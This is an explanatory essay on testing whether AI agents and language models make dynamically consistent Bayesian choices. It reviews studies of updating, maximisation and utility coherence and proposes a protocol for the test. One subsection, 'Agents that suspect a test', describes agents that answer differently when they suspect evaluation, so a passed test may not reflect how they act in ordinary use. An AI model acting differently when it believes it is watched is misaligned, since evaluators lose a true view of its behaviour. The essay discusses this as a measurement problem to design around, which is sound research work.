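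When we know the payoffs, we can also infer something about the agent's beliefs from its choices. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to arm 1 being the one that pays. If the agent stays with an arm that pays and switches from one that doesn't, it expects to earn 1 + p by starting with arm 1 and 2 − p by starting with arm 2. An agent that starts with arm 1 must therefore think p is at least 1/2. We could not infer this from a contingent plan if the utilities were unknown.

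The conclusions depend on the assumed payoffs. An agent that dislikes payouts and starts with the arm it considers less likely to pay should leave that arm if it pays and stay if it doesn't. The reward that a developer used in training is a natural choice of payoff, but an agent that fails the test against that reward may have learned to value something else. The failure shows only that no prior makes the agent's behaviour optimal for that reward.

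The calculation also grows quickly with the number of pulls. With two possible results per pull, a policy must specify one choice at the start, two after the first pull, four after the second and so on. There are eight possible policies for two pulls, 128 for three and 2¹⁰²³ for ten. For larger problems, researchers need methods that don't list every policy, such as proposing a prior and working backwards to find the best policy for it.

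### A protocol that restores the basic setting

If the payoffs are unknown, the experimenter can still use Green and Park's condition by removing the features that made it fail. To do this, they freeze the agent's weights (the numerical parameters set in training), present each history in a new session, and ask for one final choice that affects nothing afterwards.

For the two-armed machine, the experimenter decides in advance which arms to pull and carries out the pulls. The agent sees the results so far and names the arm it wants for a single final pull. It has no reason to explore, because it will never use what it learns from that pull. In the opera example, the experimenter tells the agent the title, or says it isn't yet known, and asks only how to spend the evening.

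The remaining requirements come mostly from the assumptions of the basic setting:

- The actions and their meanings have to be the same at every history. Any payoff should arrive on the same date, so that an early choice isn't worth more than a late one.
- The experimenter should draw the point at which the agent must choose at random, and say so.
- The experimenter should tell the agent which observations are possible and how they arise.
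- The record should show that the experimenter, not the agent, made any earlier moves. An agent that reads a list of strange actions under its own name may draw conclusions about itself or about the situation.

Freezing the weights ensures that the same agent answers at every history. If the agent learned from each question, the recorded plan would combine the choices of many slightly different agents, and a violation might show only that the agent had changed between questions.

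The protocol tests how the agent judges final choices on given evidence, which is only part of what it does in a long task. An agent could pass and still explore badly or fail to carry out a sequence of steps it would endorse if asked.

### Random answers and ties

A language model usually samples its answers at random, so the same question can get different answers. The experimenter can turn off sampling and record only the most probable answer, but this makes a preference of 51% look the same as one of 99%. If the model gives "home" a probability of 49% before the title is shown and 51% after either title, the record will show a violation based on a difference of two percentage points.

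Asking the question several times is more informative. For the earlier agent that slips 5% of the time, taking the majority of five answers reduces the error rate of each recorded choice to about 0.1%. Its failure rate on the tree with seven branching histories falls from about 29% to below 1%. This assumes the slips are independent. A model that tends to pick whichever option comes first will make the same mistake five times, so the experimenter should also vary the order of the options.

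When the answers split evenly, the experimenter might record indifference. Thornley's example suggests improving one option slightly and asking again. An indifferent agent should now choose the improved option every time. If its answers still split, it may have a preferential gap.

The agent may also be unable to tell close options apart. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) models an AI system that is only approximately rational and distinguishes two options only if their expected utilities differ by more than some threshold. Such a system can violate the part of Green and Park's condition that deals with ties. Suppose the threshold is 1, the two titles are equally likely, and staying at home is better than going out by 1.5 under *Fidelio* and by 0.2 under *Tosca*. The system chooses to stay at home after "*Fidelio*" and treats the options as tied after "*Tosca*". It also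 treats them as tied beforehand, because the average advantage is 0.85, whereas a consistent agent would then choose only to stay at home.

The same system can't violate one-step consistency through clear choices, because if staying at home wins by more than 1 after every title, it also wins by more than 1 on average. An experimenter should therefore take a clear reversal more seriously than a tie where the condition requires a strict choice.

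### Memory and the number of queries

Each history needs a new session because an agent that remembers earlier questions may answer differently. It might repeat its previous answer to appear consistent, or take the repeated question as a hint that the answer was wrong. Thornley's rule about options already turned down would also affect its choices. The experimenter has to switch off any notes or user profiles that carry over between sessions and put the complete record of observations into each new session. If the agent's internal state builds up as it receives observations, the experimenter can reset that state and replay the observations in order.

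A tree with three rounds of yes-or-no observations has 15 histories, so collecting five answers at each history takes 75 queries. Ten rounds give 2,047 histories and 10,235 queries. Splitting observations into yes-or-no pieces makes the test more powerful, as the earlier figures for random choice showed, but also adds histories.

More histories also mean more false alarms. With ten rounds there are 1,023 branching histories, and the agent that slips 5% of the time would produce about one false violation per tree even with five answers at each history. With nine answers, the rate falls to about one per thirty trees. Alternatively, the experimenter can collect a few answers at every history, then many more wherever a violation appears, and use only the new answers to confirm it.

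Looking for a violation takes far fewer queries than showing that there are none. A single violation involves one history and its immediate successors, so with yes-or-no observations an experimenter can check for one by testing three histories. If the tree is too large to test in full, the experimenter can test a sample of these groups, but finding no violations in the sample doesn't establish that the rest of the plan is consistent.

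### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may choose differently if it thinks someone is testing it. If its suspicion is the same at every history, the experimenter still gets a genuine contingent plan, but only the one the agent follows under test. The agent could follow a different plan in ordinary use, and the result would not apply to that plan.

If an agent suspects a test in some histories but not others, the experimenter may record false violations. Suppose an agent would normally go out before it knows the title, and would also go out for *Tosca* but not for *Fidelio*. Requests that contain a title seem artificial to it, so it suspects a test and gives the cautious answer, "home". The record then shows "out now, home after either title", although the agent's ordinary choices are consistent. This happens because the agent has learned something from the request that isn't in the experimenter's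 tree.

The experimenter can reduce this problem by keeping the format, length and tone of the questions the same at every history, and by modelling the questions on requests the agent receives in normal use. The experimenter can also run the whole tree twice, once with clear signs of a test and once without, and compare the plans. If the plans differ, a pass in the first run is weak evidence of how the agent behaves elsewhere.

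Another approach is to treat whether the agent is being tested as one of the observations. The experimenter asks for a choice without saying whether it will have real effects, then asks again in new sessions, saying in some that it will and in others that it won't. An agent that believes these statements may reasonably choose differently in the two cases. But if it would stay at home in both and go out when it doesn't know which applies, its choices violate one-step consistency, and suspicion that it is being tested can't justify them. It is difficult to get the agent to believe the statements, because an agent that has often been given false assurances in tests has good reason to doubt new ones.

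## What experiments on trained systems have found

As of October 2026, no published study appears to apply one-step consistency to a trained agent or a language model. The economist Andrews (2026) similarly writes in *Revealed Rationality* that he knows of no revealed-preference test of subjective expected utility on data from language models. The test he has in mind applies to an agent that divides a budget among bets on different states, at several sets of prices. The agent's choices pass exactly when one full-support prior and one concave utility function for money explain every division.

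Existing experiments test parts of the hypothesis that an agent's plan fits a prior and utility function. The plan fits if the agent updates by Bayes' rule, takes the action with the highest expected utility, and has the same utilities at every history. Some experiments test updating by looking only at a model's probabilities. Others test maximisation by comparing a model's choices with its stated probabilities. Others test whether a model's utilities are stable by checking whether a single ranking of outcomes explains many of its choices.

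### The closest existing design

In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published experiments with almost the same structure as the opera example. In one, people played a game in which defecting earned more than cooperating, whatever the other player did. They cooperated more often when they didn't know the other player's choice than when they knew it, whichever choice it was. Psychologists call this the disjunction effect.

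*Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) tests language models on this game. The goal is to simulate people, so a model does well when it reproduces the human reversal. The same prompts could test consistency if researchers counted the reversal as a failure.

Percentages alone can mislead in such a test. Suppose everyone chooses to go out before the newspaper arrives, but once it has arrived, half would stay at home only for *Tosca* and the other half only for *Fidelio*. The share staying at home then rises from zero to half after either title, even though no individual violates one-step consistency. A language model that samples its answers at random raises the same problem, because its sessions can differ from one another as people do.

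More extreme percentages can reveal violations. If 90% stay at home after *Tosca* and 90% after *Fidelio*, at least 80% would stay at home in both cases. Consistency requires those people to stay at home beforehand too, so a figure below 80% beforehand would be a violation.

### Predictions about later observations

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested how models update their predictions, without asking them to make choices. In-context learning means learning a pattern from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. They told models that a series of coin tosses was independent, showed them 20, 50 or 100 results, and had them continue the series. Given only these results, a Bayesian who accepts that description assigns the same probability of heads to every later toss.

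This test requires more than the averaging rule for a single event. If we calculate a model's probability for the hundredth toss by letting it generate the tosses in between, that probability is automatically the average of its later probabilities for the same toss. A model can fail this test because the test compares *different* tosses, which a Bayesian would treat as interchangeable.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though they used GPT-4 in only some of the tests. For each setting, they sampled 200 continuations and compared the average result in the first half with that in the second. They then checked whether the difference fell within the range that a simulated Bayesian would produce.

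Most models passed when the continuations were half as long as the original data, with GPT-4 the main exception. Models failed more often when the continuations were twice as long as the data.

The models did worse with numbers from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a known variance of 1. In the main test, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated from Bayesian behavior. But GPT-3.5's numbers had a variance of only 0.711, while a Bayesian's predictions would have a variance above 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to the known variance. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a made-up diagnostic task with 80 continuations.

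Small errors in a long continuation can make a model look non-Bayesian. If a model has a 1% chance of losing track of the task at each toss, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 tosses. Falck and colleagues therefore kept most continuations short and removed outliers. A model might also doubt that the tosses are independent, in which case it could expect later tosses to differ from earlier ones and still be Bayesian.

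*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) adds that a model simulating survey respondents one at a time should revise its predictions as respondents accumulate. The predictions can change in any single run without failing the test, which rules out only drift that is predictable on average.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) replied with a more ordinary task, asking Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row with the earlier answers visible. Across 50 questions, they measured how far the model's probabilities for its next answer differed from those for a later one. In their main example, the probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Drift fell when they started by showing the model a few answers it had given independently, and fell further after additional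 training.

This is weaker evidence of Bayesian updating than it may seem, because the model receives no new evidence about the question. Its probabilities could settle because it copies its own recent answers. The instruction to answer repeatedly also seems to lower the model's accuracy. On one set of questions, Llama's accuracy was 78% when asked directly but 50% in the repeated format, and adding five independent answers to the prompt brought it back to 78%. Kim and colleagues describe the property they test as necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference.

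### Agents trained across many tasks

Agents trained specifically to adapt have come closer to the Bayesian ideal. In meta-learning, developers train an agent with memory on many tasks drawn from some distribution, so that it learns how to learn within each task. A Bayesian whose prior was the training distribution would follow the policy with the highest average reward across those tasks, so successful training should produce an agent that acts like this Bayesian.

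Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared meta-trained agents with Bayes-optimal ones on prediction tasks and on bandit tasks, which resemble a two-armed slot machine. The two kinds of agent behaved alike, and their internal computations were similar in the sense that one could approximately simulate the other.

The experiment tests updating and maximisation together, with the reward fixing the utilities. It is more demanding than a test of one-step consistency because the researchers know which prior the agent should have. But the argument covers only situations that arise in training, because an agent gains nothing from behaving well at histories it never encounters there.

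Developers may also want an agent that is not Bayesian. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) modifies training to make agents sensitive to risk and ambiguity, and suggests that this could help in safety-critical situations. Like the urn bettor, an agent that dislikes ambiguity can violate one-step consistency if it evaluates its options afresh after each observation. Such a violation could result from successful training.

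### Updating over several rounds

Qiu and colleagues (2026), cited by Andrews, found that language models given evidence in stages failed to apply Bayes' rule correctly, but improved greatly after training on a Bayesian model's predictions. The improvement carried over to new tasks.

This comparison concerns updating alone, and it is stricter than one-step consistency because the Bayesian model supplies the correct answer.

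*Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a measure that can be computed without knowing the correct answers. Researchers record the probability a model gives each of many claims before and after it reasons or sees evidence, then test whether the initial probability predicts the change. If claims that start at 0.8 move to 0.9 and claims that start at 0.2 move to 0.1, the changes are +0.1 and −0.1, so the slope of change against initial probability is 0.2/0.6, or one third. A positive slope suggests that the model is entrenching what it already believed.

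A Bayesian can also have a positive slope if her initial probabilities were too cautious. If she gives 0.6 to claims that are nearly always true, good evidence will usually raise that probability. The score therefore depends on both how the model updates and how accurate its expectations about the evidence are.

Some errors arise before any updating. Wills tested GPT-5's probability judgements on a task from a large study of people. The model's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 1, but it sometimes gave "A and B" a higher probability than one of its parts, which no prior permits.

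Overall success rates can also hide how a model responds to particular histories. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) compared language models with people on four tasks that involved learning from payoffs. The models showed human-like biases overall, but they reacted to recent results very differently from people.

### Whether choices follow from beliefs

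In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) separate errors of belief from errors of choice. They first give a model evidence and ask for the probability of an event. They then present the same evidence with the penalty for each mistake, and ask for a probability and a decision.

In one case, the model must decide whether to offer support to a student who might drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who drops out costs 1,000. If p is the probability of dropping out, the expected cost is 100(1 − p) for offering support and 1,000p for doing nothing. The model should therefore offer support if p is at least 1/11, or about 9%.

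One study tested three sizes each of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, all small models, on 200 cases from 20 datasets. Each case was combined with five pairs of costs and eight ways of presenting the decision, and each combination was run twice, giving 16,000 prompts for each prompting method. Before further training, the models acted against the probabilities they had just stated and changed those probabilities when shown the costs. Training on examples of the correct procedure made them substantially more coherent, including on subjects that the training had not covered.

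This is mainly a test of maximisation, because the prompt supplies the utilities. Its measure of changing beliefs also shows how much apparent inconsistency can come from random sampling. Yamin and colleagues average five answers to get the model's initial probability, then compare it with a single answer given alongside the decision. If individual answers have a standard deviation of σ₁ in the first context and σ₂ in the second, a model whose beliefs haven't changed will still appear to move by an average of

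√(2/π) · √(σ₂² + σ₁²/5).

If both standard deviations are 0.1, this is almost 9 percentage points.

Larger models seem to do better. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether a model's stated probabilities contain all the information its choices depend on, while allowing any utility function and some randomness. In medical diagnosis tasks, models often failed this test, but the strongest failed only slightly. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models accept or reject contracts for tasks they might not be able to complete. Their decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates of success, though those estimates could be wrong.

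Even a model with good probabilities can make choices that don't follow from them. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had language models choose between a safe and a risky asset after seeing images unrelated to the payoffs. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points, but the models' stated probabilities hardly changed and stayed close to Bayesian benchmarks. Faulty updating therefore probably doesn't explain the result, but a failure to maximise or a change in attitude to risk could.

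*Represented but Not Used* (2026) finds that language-model agents can represent the future value of an action internally without reliably using it to decide. Adjusting the relevant internal activity improved their decisions in both environments tested, which suggests that maximisation is the weak step.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) suggests that language models may act as posterior samplers. Such an agent picks one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and does what would be best if that hypothesis were true. The opera-goer who gives *Tosca* a probability of 0.6 would go out 60% of the time, whereas an expected-utility maximiser with her utilities would always go. A researcher could easily mistake the sampler's mixed answers for indifference.

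### Whether choices fit a stable utility function

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a language model's stated preferences across many scenarios fit one utility function (*Utility Engineering*, 2025). They found that more capable models had more coherent preferences, and concluded that value systems were emerging in these models. Their experiments test whether utilities are stable, and partly whether models follow expected utility, but they don't test how models update their beliefs.

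In later stress tests, Andrews, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found that substantial incoherence remained in these preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that results of this kind change with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. It recommends treating them as diagnostics of a trained system rather than as evidence that a model has a stable utility function.

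Tests based on Afriat's theorem have given the most favourable results. Andrews describes a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 allocated budgets in four domains: risk, time, social preferences and food. On average, removing all inconsistencies would have required shrinking the budgets by less than 0.3% in every domain, which made GPT-3.5 more consistent than people in comparable experiments. But each problem involved only two goods and the number of budgets was limited, so there were fewer opportunities for inconsistency. Andrews also cites a study in which giving models different expert roles substantially reduced their consistency.

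More recent models still give inconsistent answers when the form of the question changes. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The models tended to choose a likely small gain over an unlikely large one, but to price the unlikely one higher.

Suppose a model says it would sell the safe gamble for no less than $200 and the risky one for no less than $250, but chooses the safe gamble over the risky one. Its prices imply that it prefers the risky gamble to $225 and $225 to the safe gamble, so no single ranking fits all three preferences. However, the model might have interpreted the request for a price as a question about bargaining.

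*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) estimated how much models discount later rewards. The rates varied greatly between trials and often differed from the theoretical values by a factor of 100 to 400, whereas people were more than 90% consistent.

Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz found that GPT-4 avoided the Allais preferences but showed the Ellsberg ones, both of which violate the sure-thing principle. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models chose between a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning and one with unknown odds. One method of making a model act as if it were sad reduced its preference for the known odds. If an agent's dislike of unknown odds varies like this between prompts, a researcher could record a violation in one run of a decision tree and none in the next.

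Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, replaces a pass-or-fail verdict with a number α. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(α × its expected utility), so α = 0 means random choice and a very large α means almost perfect maximisation. He tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on insurance claims and Ellsberg-style urns, varying the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. He detected an effect of temperature on α in two of the four combinations of model and task. He could infer little about the models' beliefs and utilities separately from their choices, as expected, because the two trade off in a contingent plan. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) avoids this problem by asking models for their probabilities before inferring their utilities.

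Long tasks can also test whether an agent's behaviour stays consistent over time. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov (2026) placed language-model agents in a 20-step setting modelled on studies of delayed gratification and recorded when each first claimed its reward. He also analysed 13,780 explanations from agents that ended an episode by claiming, and found that longer deliberation was associated with more self-contradiction among these agents.

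This comes closest to testing dynamic consistency, but a claim at step 12 is inconsistent only if the agent had planned to wait longer. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) separates several other explanations, including a strong preference for immediate rewards, failure to look far enough ahead, random error and a tendency to repeat the last action. Of these, only the preference for immediate rewards is part of the agent's utility function.

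Wording affects nearly all of these results. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* finds that small cues that shift human choices slightly have much larger effects on language models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that a model that is coherent about economic content does not necessarily ignore features that should make no economic difference. A model can therefore have orderly preferences under each wording of a question, but different preferences under different wordings.

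### The order of the evidence

When observations are independent and come from the same source, their order should not affect what an agent concludes, but language models are often sensitive to it. Falck and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which reordering the examples in a prompt changed a model's text classification performance from state of the art to random guessing.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, also find that order changes a model's predictions, and trace the effect to how the model encodes each word's position. But they argue that the predictions remain close to Bayesian ones. The models' predictions were closer to standard Bayesian estimates than to the observed frequencies, especially when there was little data. After one coin toss that lands heads, for example, the observed frequency of heads is 1, while the Bayesian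 estimate is 3/4.

These studies measure predictions, so they test updating but do not show how often reordering the observations would change an agent's choice. A choice that changed with the order would not in itself violate one-step consistency, because "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" are different histories in the tree.

### A design for a current model

An experimenter could run the missing test with a few hundred short queries. Suppose a language model has to decide whether to keep a factory pump running overnight or shut it down. Three sensors report vibration, temperature and pressure, in that order, and each reading is either normal or high. This gives 15 possible histories, including the one with no readings yet, and seven of them have at least one reading still to come.

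In each query, the experimenter follows the protocol above and tells the agent that no more readings will arrive before the decision. The experimenter uses five wordings and both orders of the two options, and samples each combination twice, which gives 20 answers at each history and 300 in all. The mixture is the same at every history so that effects of wording aren't mistaken for responses to the readings.

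One possible violation is that the model shuts the pump down when the vibration is high and the temperature is unknown, but keeps it running after either temperature reading. The experimenter counts how many of the 60 answers at these three histories match that pattern. A consistent agent can match it at no more than two of the three, so even if the model acted like a different consistent agent in every session, it would match at most 40 times on average.

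The experimenter records a violation if at least 51 of the 60 answers match. Suppose the model shuts the pump down 18 times out of 20 before the temperature reading, keeps it running 19 times out of 20 after a normal reading, and keeps it running 16 times out of 20 after a high one. That makes 53 matches, so the experimenter records a violation. If the last figure were 11, the total of 48 would be too low to count as one.

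There are 14 such patterns to check, two at each of the seven histories. The table gives the highest probability that a model acting consistently in each session would trigger at least one false alarm, and the probability of detecting a real reversal if the model sometimes gives the wrong answer by mistake.

| Answers per history | Total queries | Matches needed | False alarm, at most | Detection with 5% mistakes | Detection with 10% mistakes |
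|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 15 of 15 | 3% | 46% | 21% |
| 10 | 150 | 27 of 30 | 5% | 94% | 65% |
| 20 | 300 | 51 of 60 | 2% | 99.9% | 93% |

Five answers are enough if the model follows a single plan and occasionally slips. This test needs more than five because it allows the model's plan to change between sessions. It detects only clear reversals, so it doesn't check the part of Green and Park's condition that deals with ties.

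Before accepting a violation, the experimenter should repeat the three histories with new wordings, and add a small bonus for keeping the pump running to rule out indifference. An agent that prefers to shut the pump down before the temperature reading should do so despite the bonus.

The experimenter can then look for the cause by asking the model how likely the pump is to fail overnight, using further sessions. If its answers are 30% before the temperature reading and 10% after either result, the problem is probably in its updating. If the first figure lies between the later ones, the next step is to tell the model the costs of a failure and of an unnecessary shutdown. If the reversal then disappears, this suggests that the model had been assuming different costs after different histories. If the reversal remains and is inconsistent with the stated costs and the model's own probabilities,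 the model is failing to maximise expected utility.
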